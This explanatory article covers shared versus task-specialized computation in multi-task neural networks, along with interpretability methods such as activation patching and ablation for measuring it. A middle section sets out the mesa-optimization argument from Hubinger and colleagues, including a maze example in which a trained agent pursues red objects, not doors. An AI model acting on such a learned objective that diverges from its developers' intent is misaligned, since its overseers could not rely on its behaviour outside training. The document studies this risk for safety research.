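# Shared computation and task-specialized modules in neural networks trained on many tasks

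## Networks trained on many tasks and three ways they could work inside

Multi-task training means training one neural network, with one set of parameters, on several tasks. It is now the usual way to build general-purpose artificial intelligence. The same language model translates, answers questions, writes computer code and does arithmetic. Good performance on all of these tasks does not reveal how the network works inside. It might use one procedure for every task, build each task from shared parts, or have a separate mechanism for each. These possibilities differ in whether the number of separately learned parts grows as fast as the number of tasks. That growth is relevant to the AI safety question of whether training on many different tasks tends to produce networks with objectives of their own.

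### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its simple units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number, called its activation. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Later layers build on the features that earlier layers detect. In a network that processes images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers may pick out edges and deeper layers may combine them into faces. A feature can correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, which is a particular pattern of activation across many neurons.

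Nobody writes these features in by hand; training finds them. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of the desired ones, and an algorithm called gradient descent lowers it. At each step the algorithm works out how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The algorithm then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

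θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ denotes the parameters, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. Training repeats this step many times on different examples.

Developers train large language models in stages. Pre-training teaches the network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, the network produces outputs, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

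Most current models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of blocks. An attention block contains several attention heads, each of which moves information between positions in the text, for example from a name to a later pronoun. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small ordinary network that processes the information at each position separately. Researchers usually search among the attention heads and MLP blocks for the components behind a particular ability.

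### Many tasks, one set of parameters

With several tasks, the usual loss is a weighted sum of the losses on the individual tasks:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so every task whose loss depends on a parameter contributes to each update of that parameter.

Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997) explains why training one network on several related tasks can help. Caruana's networks had a hidden layer that fed a separate output for each task. If two tasks benefit from the same hidden feature and the training labels contain errors, the network learns the feature more accurately because two sets of labels average out more of the error than one. A feature may also be hard to learn from one task but easy to learn from another, and once the network has learned it from the easy task, it can use it for the hard one. On a simulated road, adding eight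 related tasks, such as locating the road's edges, cut the error in predicting the steering direction by about 16% compared with the best network trained on steering alone. The benefit disappeared when Caruana shuffled the extra tasks' labels among the examples, which broke their connection with the main task.

Caruana pointed out that some units in a shared hidden layer can specialize in one task or a few, because the connections from those units to the other outputs can stay weak. Caruana trained a network on 120 tasks of the form "if A is greater than one half, output B, otherwise output C", where A, B and C were chosen from six variables. The network had only 64 hidden units, too few for each task to have its own. Even so, tasks with more variables in common relied more on the same hidden units, while tasks with none in common tended to use different ones.

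A language model is a less obvious case, since its pre-training has a single objective, predicting the next token. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued for counting this as multi-task training. Learning one task means estimating p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A system for many tasks must estimate p(output | input, task), and text can describe the task as well as the input and output. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as a news story that quotes a politician in French and then gives the English. A network that predicts such passages well has to translate. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about eight million web documents. On a test of questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using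 the test's 127,000 training examples. Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, describes next-word prediction on large datasets as "massively multi-task learning". As a result, no list of the tasks exists, and how many a language model has learned depends partly on how finely an observer divides them.

### Three pictures of a network that adds, subtracts and sorts

Suppose a network receives some whole numbers and an instruction to add them, subtract one from another, or sort them in ascending order.

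A network could do all its tasks with a *general procedure*, a single algorithm that takes the particular task as an input. The algorithm might work as an interpreter, looking up a short recipe for "add" or "sort" and carrying it out step by step. Or it might search, generating candidate answers and keeping the one that passes a test for the task.

Another possibility is that the network has *reused parts*, each of which carries out a step that several tasks need. Addition and subtraction both go column by column and pass a one between columns, as a carry or a borrow. Subtraction also requires finding which number is larger, because that determines the sign of the answer. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives an exact method for subtraction in which comparing the digits in each column determines both the borrows and the sign. Sorting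 also requires comparing numbers, which *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) breaks down into comparing their lengths and then, if the lengths are equal, comparing the first digits that differ. One part for comparing numbers could therefore serve both subtraction and sorting.

The network could instead consist of *specialists*, components that each serve only one task or one narrow group of tasks. It would have an adder, a subtractor and a sorter, and the subtractor and the sorter would each learn their own way of comparing numbers.

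The three pictures lead to different predictions about what happens when the network has to learn a fourth task, such as reporting the largest number in a list, and when a researcher switches off part of the network (ablation).

| Picture | A fourth task: report the largest number | Ablation of one piece |
|---|---|---|
| General procedure | The network needs a representation of the new task; the existing procedure does the rest | Damage to the procedure harms every task |
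| Reused parts | The comparison part does most of the work; the network learns how to connect it and adds any missing step | Loss of the comparison part harms subtraction and sorting and spares addition |
| Specialists | The network learns a new piece of machinery from the beginning | Loss of the sorter harms sorting alone |

If a network uses a general procedure, the number of separately learned parts stays roughly constant as the number of tasks grows. If it uses specialists, the number of parts grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If it reuses parts, the number grows more slowly than that, at a rate that depends on how well the existing parts cover the new tasks. A few parts can cover many tasks when combined, since ten parts taken three at a time give 120 different sets. But multiplication, as a fourth task, would probably require more new parts than finding the largest number.

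In the ablation column, failure on all tasks is weak evidence for a general procedure. Every task in the example begins with reading digits, so damaging the layers that read digits would harm all of them, even if the rest of the network consisted of task-specialized modules. Selective failures are more informative, but measuring how much computation two tasks share is a separate problem.

### Mixtures

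Nothing obliges a network to match one picture throughout, and small networks trained on arithmetic show several combinations.

Quirke and colleagues studied a case close to the invented one, but without sorting. They trained small transformers to add and subtract, in some cases starting from the weights of a network that could already add. Before training one of these networks, they inserted 48 components from the addition model, each an attention head or an MLP block at one position in the text. After training, 42 of the 48 were used for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for subtractions with a negative answer. A component that had added two digits typically came to compute their difference as well. Starting from an addition model favoured reuse, but the researchers also found reuse in networks that learned both operations from scratch. In the one network where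 they checked, information about carries and information about borrows lay along nearly perpendicular directions, so the two remained largely separate even though the operations shared components.

Networks can also fail to reuse a computation when two tasks require the same operation. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. The networks learned addition twice, although one adder would have been enough. When the researchers removed the weights that a simple layered network needed for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell to 20%, while accuracy on the other stayed at 94%. They also trained networks to add and to multiply through the same inputs and outputs. Those networks shared more weights between the two operations in the first and last layers than in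 the middle. The researchers concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. A language model receives every task and gives every answer as text, so its setup is closer to the one that encouraged sharing, although networks this small are weak evidence about language models.

The balance can also shift with depth. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one network on five rules: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They added a penalty to the loss that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Weights in the early layers tended to matter to several rules, and weights in the deeper layers to one rule or a few. When the researchers kept only the weights most important to a single rule, the network retained much of its accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy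 on the others. The deepest hidden layer typically scored 0.88 with a fairly strong penalty and 0.28 with none, on a measure that rises as the important weights concentrate on single rules. Specialization in a network therefore depends on the training method as well as the tasks.

All these pictures use steps a person would take, but a network may divide the work differently. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to sort numbers. The transformers learned the length of the numbers early, then learned to rank the digits in the different columns all at once, whereas a person would look at a later column only to break a tie. Their characteristic mistake was to mix up the digits of similar numbers, for example turning 4127 and 4135 into 4125 and 4137, which could not happen in a procedure that moved whole numbers around.

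### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The safety question concerns whether a trained network might itself be an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a set of options for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings for those with a low loss. The paper calls it the *base optimizer* because it selects the network's parameters. A trained network is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta") if it also searches over options, such as plans or answers, for those that score well on an internal objective.

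A network is a mesa-optimizer when the algorithm it runs is a search of this kind. The term refers to the network itself, not to a second agent hidden inside it. Good results alone do not meet the definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but the person who designed it did the searching, not the cap.

Generality and optimization are therefore different properties. In the arithmetic example, a general procedure that generated candidate answers and tested them would count as a mesa-optimizer, but one that followed stored recipes would not. A specialist that searched through moves in a single board game could also count. The argument that diverse training tasks favour mesa-optimizers involves both properties, because it assumes that one general search is easier to learn than many specialists.

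Training poses a safety problem because it selects a network for scoring well on the developers' objective but does not ensure that the network adopts that objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose internal objective was to reach red things would do as well in training as one that aimed for doors, but in a maze with blue doors it would navigate skilfully to other red things.

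## Why diverse tasks are expected to produce a learned optimizer

In the paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect diverse training tasks to favour mesa-optimizers. A network that searches can adapt to situations that training did not cover, and a search procedure can be much shorter than the list of learned responses it replaces. Their argument was theoretical, because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) also lists diversity, compression and the need for planning as pressures that make mesa-optimizers likely in capable systems.

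### Optimization in training and at run time

The argument assumes that reaching a given level of performance requires a minimum amount of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Choosing one policy (a rule for deciding what to do) out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted a version of the argument, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, on an online forum. A commenter there suggested applying the measure to gradient descent by estimating what fraction of all parameter settings would give a loss as low as the trained network's. If the fraction is one in a million, training applied about 20 bits of optimization.

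Optimization can take place during training, when the base optimizer selects a network with well-tuned responses, or at run time, when the network itself searches for a good action. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so searching at run time would not improve play. Chess, Go and shogi have far too many positions for simple rules. In 2019 the best programs for these games combined a trained network with a hand-written tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies.

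A network that searches only has to find a good action for its current situation, while responses built in by training have to work in every situation the network may meet. If most situations are new, a network that searches can adjust immediately, but one that does not can adjust only after the base optimizer trains it further. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect search to be more valuable in more diverse environments, and suggest that training each system on a narrow range of tasks might make mesa-optimizers less likely.

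Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the point with evolution, which they treat as a base optimizer. Evolution had to spread its selection over a wide range of conditions, so plants have fairly simple responses, while animals with nervous systems can work out more complex behaviour for themselves. They warn elsewhere in the paper that the comparison would fail under close scrutiny.

Readers of the forum version questioned how well search copes with variety. One pointed out that search generalizes only if the system can identify its options, predict their consequences and judge those consequences correctly. A chess program has the exact rules of the game, but a network in an unfamiliar environment would have to learn that environment's rules. The same reader thought that a large enough network could reach any level of performance with heuristics (learned rules of thumb) alone.

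Another reader replied with a counterexample. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each turn a cryptographic function scrambles the result. The first player wins if the scrambled string starts with a 1 after ten turns. Scrambling leaves no pattern for a heuristic to exploit, so a player has to try the possible continuations. The first reader accepted this and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them. Variety therefore favours search most clearly when the instances share few regularities, because heuristics that exploit shared regularities can also work in new situations.

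### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues express the argument in a small model. An environment consists of N instances, such as N different mazes, and each instance requires a completely distinct policy. The base optimizer has a fixed amount of optimization to spend. It can spend some of it on producing a network that searches and the rest on tuning the network's responses directly. The best division is

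x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x]

where

- P is the total optimization power of the base optimizer, in bits, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps;
- x is the optimization that the trained network itself performs on each instance;
- f(x) is the part of P that the base optimizer must spend to get a network capable of x bits of search;
- N is the number of instances;
- x* is the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible, which is what "argmax" means.

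The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning for individual instances. Tuning for one instance does not help with the others, so each instance receives only (P − f(x))/N. The network can apply its whole search to the current instance, so x is not divided by N. P − f(x) cannot be negative, because the base optimizer cannot use more than it has.

Suppose that P = 100 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search takes more of P than the one before. The expression becomes (100 − x²)/N + x. Its slope is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. The best x is therefore 0.5 with one instance and 5 with ten. With 20 instances it is 10, which uses all of P because 10² = 100. With more than 20 instances, the best x stays at 10.

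| Instances (N) | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The same reasoning works for other cost functions. One more bit of search takes f′(x) bits away from tuning, where f′ is the slope of f. Each instance gains one bit of search and loses f′(x)/N bits of tuning, so more search is worthwhile until f′(x) reaches N. Diverse environments favor search because the benefit of a bit of search to each instance does not depend on N, while tuning is spread over many instances and contributes almost nothing to each.

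### The assumptions

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifications, and discuss several in footnotes. They admit that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at different levels. One environment might keep the same general features and randomize the details, while another might contain two very different kinds of instance with little variation within each kind, and it is unclear which has the larger N. They suggest holding N constant at every level but one and considering how diversity changes at that level. That is enough for a thought experiment, but it does not give a value of N for a real network, because arithmetic could count as one instance, as four (one for each operation), or as one for every possible sum.

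The model also assumes that the cost of search, f(x), does not depend on N, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment. A forum reader called this plainly false, because practical search relies on domain knowledge. Finding the longest path through a set of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop and hard in general, so the best search procedure depends on the kind of problem. Hubinger and colleagues replied that the cost would vary somewhat, and in the published footnote they claim only that it is "relatively independent" of the environment.

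The size of that dependence matters a great deal. If f(x) rose in proportion to the number of instances, so that f(x) = N × x², the expression would become 100/N − x² + x. The best x would then be 0.5 whatever the number of instances.

The assumption most relevant to multi-task training is that every instance requires a completely distinct policy, which is why the model divides the tuning by N. Another forum reader objected that GPT-2 performed well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. The reader argued that if tasks overlap in this way, adding tasks increases the return on training effort, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

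### An amended model with reusable parts

A small change to the model makes it possible to drop this assumption. The amended version is an illustration and does not appear in the 2019 paper. Suppose that a network can build its N tasks from M reusable parts, and that tuning a part benefits every task that uses it. The base optimizer then has to divide its tuning among M parts:

x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/M + x]

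With the same P and f(x), the best x is M/2, up to the cap of 10. If there are four parts, the best x is 2, however many tasks there are. Each task then receives (100 − 4)/4 + 2 = 26 bits of optimization, 24 from tuning and 2 from search. If 100 tasks have nothing in common, each receives 10 bits, all from search.

If every new task needs a new part, the number of parts M equals the number of tasks N, and the original result still holds. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how quickly M grows with N.

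| Growth in the number of parts | Best x with 100 tasks | Number of tasks at which search takes the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| M stays at 4 | 2 | Never |
| M = log₂N (one new part each time the number of tasks doubles) | 3.3 | About 1 million |
| M = √N | 5 | 400 |
| M = N/5 (one new part for every five tasks) | 10 | 100 |
| M = N | 10 | 20 |

The argument therefore still holds if tasks share some parts. If the number of parts grows in proportion to the number of tasks, even with only one new part for every five tasks, sufficiently diverse training still favours search. If it grows much more slowly, training may favour search only weakly at any realistic number of tasks.

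Pierucci and colleagues make a stronger claim than the one in the original model. They write that encoding policies directly would take exponentially more parameters as environments become more varied. This is correct for a network that stores a separate policy for every combination of conditions, since ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations. But if the network can handle each condition with its own part and combine the results, ten parts may be enough. Evidence from gradients, transfer experiments, circuits and game-playing agents bears on how fast M grows with N in real networks.

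The amended model also makes simplifying assumptions. It assumes that combining parts requires no learning, whereas a real network has to learn which parts a task needs and how to pass information between them. It assumes that the same tuning of a part suits every task that uses it. It also assumes that a task gains no more from using three parts than from using one. If the gains added up, direct tuning would help more and the best x would be lower.

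The choice of x² also means that a small amount of search requires almost no bits, which is why the best x is above zero even for a single instance. A real search procedure is useless until it can both generate options and evaluate them. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent, which moves by small improvements, may fail to reach an algorithm that brings no benefit until much of it is in place. Requiring an extra 25 bits for any amount of search represents part of this difficulty. Search then increases the total only when there are more than ten parts, so with four parts the best x is zero.

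Finally, in the model, search and reusable parts are alternatives, although a search procedure could itself be a part that several tasks use. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way this might happen. People often act as optimizers, so a network that learns to predict people may learn to reason about optimization and then use the same computation to optimize. A forum reader doubted this, since reasoning about photosynthesis does not enable a system to photosynthesize, but allowed that optimization might be different because it is so generic.

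### The compression argument

The other half of the 2019 argument applies even without many instances. Base optimizers tend to favour simple networks over complex ones that perform equally well, and a search procedure can be a short description of complex behaviour. Suppose the task is to solve one long maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, training on this one maze might produce a network that can solve all mazes. Compression does little for a classifier trained on random noise, because the noise has no pattern to exploit.

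Hubinger explained the emphasis on simplicity in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A network that searches and a network with many heuristics may behave identically in training, so their performance cannot determine which one training produces. That depends on the training process's inductive biases, its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

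A preference for short descriptions can also favour a library of reusable parts. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) explain this with computer programs in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*. They divide a program into a library of functions and the code that uses them, and look for the library that makes the total shortest. If a block of code occurs once in each of two programs, turning it into a function does not shorten either program alone, but it can shorten the two together because one definition replaces two copies. For example, moving a 60-line routine shared by three 100-line programs into a library reduces the total from 300 lines to about 180. If the programs are unrelated, the best joint library is their separate libraries side by side, which corresponds to M growing with N.

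A general search procedure is not always shorter than a library of recipes. Search needs a test of good answers for each task, while a library needs a recipe for each task, so search has the advantage when good answers are easier to recognize than to construct. This is true of mazes, where the test only checks whether a path leads from the start to the finish. It is less clear for translation, because judging a translation requires much of the knowledge needed to write one. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, proposes that deep learning works because it finds simple, compositional algorithms, which could be true even if the trained network does no searching of its own.

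A further objection is that a short program can take a very long time to run. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, gives the example of sorting a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order, which takes very little code but is extremely slow. A network trained by gradient descent can perform only a fixed amount of computation, so any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better policy. The post concludes that training is more likely to produce a loose collection of heuristics. It makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where there are no shortcuts and search takes little or no extra computation.

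Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that a penalty on running time would make mesa-optimizers less likely. They also noted that evolution must compress the brain's design into DNA, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. They expected mesa-optimizers to be more likely in systems that can store intermediate results and return to them, because the limit on computation is less strict there. Current language models can store and reuse results this way when they write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

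*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for the premise that networks favour simple solutions. The researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. In some experiments, the digit's colour gave a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. In others, a watermark gave a more reliable clue than shape, but using it meant memorizing many patterns. The researchers compared the networks with an ideal compressor, which needs a fixed number of bits to describe a solution and extra bits for every example the solution predicts badly. The compressor uses the simpler clue when there is little data, and switches to the more complex one when there are enough examples for its better predictions to save more bits than its longer description adds. The dataset sizes at which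 the networks switched clues correlated at 0.976 with those at which the compressor would switch.

These were modified images of digits, and the study tested which visual clues the networks used, not whether they searched or used heuristics. The study also measured a solution's simplicity by how few examples a network needed to learn it, and a search procedure that is short when written as a program could still take many examples to learn. The compressor's solution can also become more complex as data increases, which matters because language models train on enormous datasets. If a large set of specialists predicts the data slightly better than one compact procedure, enough data can justify the extra complexity.

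Pressure towards simplicity can even increase specialization. Hubinger and colleagues say that simplicity biases, including sparse connections and penalties on a network's weights, could favour a compact policy such as a mesa-optimizer. In Shi, Ouyang and Qian's arithmetic networks, however, a penalty on the weights made the deeper layers more specialized.

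## What it means for two tasks to share computation

To estimate how fast the number of separately learned parts grows with the number of tasks, a researcher needs a rule for when two tasks use the same part. Suppose addition and sorting both depend on one MLP block, but on different neurons inside it. The tasks share a part if the researcher counts blocks, but use two separate, specialized parts if the researcher counts groups of neurons.

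Task boundaries raise a similar problem. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, a forum post, treats a task as a dataset of example inputs and warns that the researcher's dataset may not match any division inside the network. It lists a dozen ways to measure how close two tasks are, based on activations, learning or weights, and says that most of the resulting numbers are meaningful only when compared with one another.

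### Levels of sharing

| Level | Two tasks share computation at this level if |
|---|---|
| Weights | both depend on the same parameters |
| Components | both depend on the same attention heads or MLP blocks |
| Neurons | both depend on the same individual neurons |
| Directions | both depend on the same patterns of activation across many neurons |
| Algorithm | the network goes through the same steps for both, wherever those steps take place |

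An ordinary transformer passes every token through all its weights, so in a crude sense all tasks share all of them. A finer distinction requires dividing the weights into pieces with separate functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this for attention layers and finds that the pieces usually span several heads, so a single head is not always the natural unit.

Two tasks can share a component without sharing an algorithm. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognizable meaning. For each head, the researchers inspected the ten directions most strongly tied to it. All ten were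 closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

This estimate relies on human judgement, but the researchers also checked one head, 10.2, experimentally. It helps copy digits from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. When the researchers ablated each head in that layer in turn, removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes another head that both continues sequences such as "first, second" and completes acronyms.

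A network can also perform the same operation in separate places for different tasks, as did the networks that learned addition twice in the experiments by Csordás and colleagues. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a milder case in a language model. In all six instruction-following tasks studied, attention heads mainly gathered and routed information about the instruction, while neurons mainly stored it and carried it out. But when the researchers restored the 2,000 upstream neurons they had identified for one task, performance usually recovered most on that task.

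A head that does related work for two tasks may do it differently for each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the facts a head responds to from how its output affects later components, since either could change with the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also cautions that a head used by several tasks may often produce a different output for each.

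### Finding the parts a task uses

The basic tool is activation patching, which compares two runs of the network. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) paired each clean input, an addition problem such as 47 + 63, with a corrupted input, another problem in the same format. A researcher runs the network on the clean input but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the probability of the correct answer drops, the component was carrying information that the answer depends on.

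Patching every component separately takes one run for each, which is expensive when the units are hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a

Here a(x) and a(x′) are the unit's activations on the clean and corrupted inputs. L, which earlier stood for the loss, here stands for the log-probability of the correct answer. If a neuron's activation changes from 2 to 5 and the slope of L is −0.4, patching it should change L by about 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. For a component with many activations, the researcher multiplies each change by its slope and adds the results.

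The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from 2 to 5. If the slope is nearly zero at the clean input but steep further on, the score will be far too small. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) instead averages the slope over several points between the two inputs; Li and Subramani used five. RelP (relevance patching) calculates the slope with modified rules that preserve the total attribution as it passes back from layer to layer.

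All these scores are zero for any unit that has the same activation in both runs, because the first factor is then zero. The method would therefore miss components that recognize a problem as addition, since they would respond the same way to 47 + 63 as to any other sum. The forum post on task structure raises this objection to an earlier analysis of GPT-2. The objection matters here because a general procedure has to represent which task it is performing, and a comparison within one task could overlook that representation.

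### Testing whether the parts belong to one task

A high score is only an estimate, so Li and Subramani also ablated the units they found by setting their activations to zero. Because removing any large piece of a network tends to lower its accuracy, they compared each circuit with a control, a random set of units from outside the circuit with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. If a network scores 90% when intact, 40% without the circuit and 80% without the control set, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 40)/90, or 0.44.

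A circuit that is necessary for one task may not be specific to it, because every other task may need the same circuit. The specificity gap measures this difference. It is the accuracy a task loses when researchers remove its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses when they remove the circuits of other tasks. A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much damage, on average, as removing the task's own.

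Li and Subramani compared the units in two circuits using the Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 24 units with 20 in common have an overlap of 20/28, or 0.71. Two random selections of a tenth of a network would overlap by only about 0.05. Circuits with a low overlap can still share important units. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), searches on different kinds of relation returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a component that transferred between them.

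### Six tasks in five language models

Li and Subramani applied these tools to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, finding an object's colour in a passage, and easy and hard school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. "Reuse" is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

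| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks recur reliably across a task's examples, but they are hardly specific to that task. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across examples. The contrast held when the researchers replaced activations with their average values instead of zero.

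If we counted components, we would therefore conclude that the number of parts barely grows with the number of tasks, while if we counted neurons, we would conclude that it grows nearly in proportion. Neither count is reliable, and counting neurons would also split a single task into many, because most of the neurons that matter for one addition problem do not matter for half of the others.

A different weakness of the component count is that its units are large. The smaller Gemma networks have only 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG filled their circuits almost entirely with them. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must have at least 22 in common, so heavy overlap was nearly unavoidable in these models. Average overlap between pairs of tasks ranged from about 0.36 to 0.80 across the models and the larger circuit sizes, and even the lowest value was far above chance. But an MLP block contains thousands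 of neurons, and zeroing the whole block removes whatever each task was using, even if the tasks used different neurons.

Some of the common parts probably do basic work that any task needs. In one Llama model, the circuits of all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also found that most of the connections common to all its tasks involved MLP blocks, and suggests that these blocks might process the input before more specialized parts use it. One of the Llama model's three shared heads looks more like a reused part in the sense of the arithmetic example. It attended to the digits in addition, the true and false values in logic and the names in sentence completion, so it may pick out the items relevant to each task.

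Li and Subramani also removed only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. For most tasks, this harmed performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception. When they removed its components, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

Looking only for units that recur across a task's examples can miss the units that determine the answer. In one Gemma model, the researchers repeated the analysis with directions from sparse autoencoders. For the name task, 256 directions recurred in at least half of the sentences, but removing them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each sentence's own top-scoring directions cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers concluded that the recurring directions encode the sentence template, while the directions that select the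 name vary from sentence to sentence.

The choice of attribution method can change a circuit more than the choice of task does. Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A researcher who used one method for addition and the other for logic could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

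EAP-IG seems preferable for components, because removing RelP's circuits did little more damage than removing random ones. For neurons, the two methods' circuits were equally necessary but overlapped by only 0.16. Two largely different sets of neurons can apparently both matter to a task, so neither set is the task's only circuit. Overlap figures are therefore comparable only within one method. The results come from small models and tasks with short answers, and may not hold for larger models or longer problems.

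### Modules that single neurons do not reveal

A network could have separate modules even if every neuron takes part in every task. For example, suppose one neuron has activation a + b and another has a − b, while task A needs only a and task B needs only b. Removing either neuron damages both tasks. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis that depends only on a and another that depends only on b, so a researcher can remove either quantity alone. If the activations are instead a + b and b, no rotation separates a from b completely, because the directions for reading a and b from the activations are not at right angles. A general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, separates them by subtracting the second activation from the first.

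In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested for modules at each of these levels. Their criterion was a double dissociation, which neuroscientists use when studying brain damage. Removing part A must harm task A and spare task B, and removing part B must do the reverse. The first result alone is not enough, since task A might just be easier to disrupt.

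The score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if that is negative. In one experiment, ten networks judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue, with an average accuracy of 87.2% on each task. Removing the motion part reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour part reduced it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The intended losses were therefore 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended losses 3.6 and 2.6 points. These averages give a score of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would be right half the time, so the score on this task cannot be much above 0.37.

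In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues used recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. The networks had 256 units and learned 11 cognitive tasks from earlier work by Yang and colleagues. Saha and colleagues compared a task that requires pointing away from a stimulus with one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They trained a linear map to divide the hidden state into a block for each task and a remainder, so that each block contained enough information to give its own task's answers. On new trials, they set one block to zero at every step, converted the result back to a hidden state, and measured accuracy on both tasks.

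| Kind of part | Score in softplus networks | Score in tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

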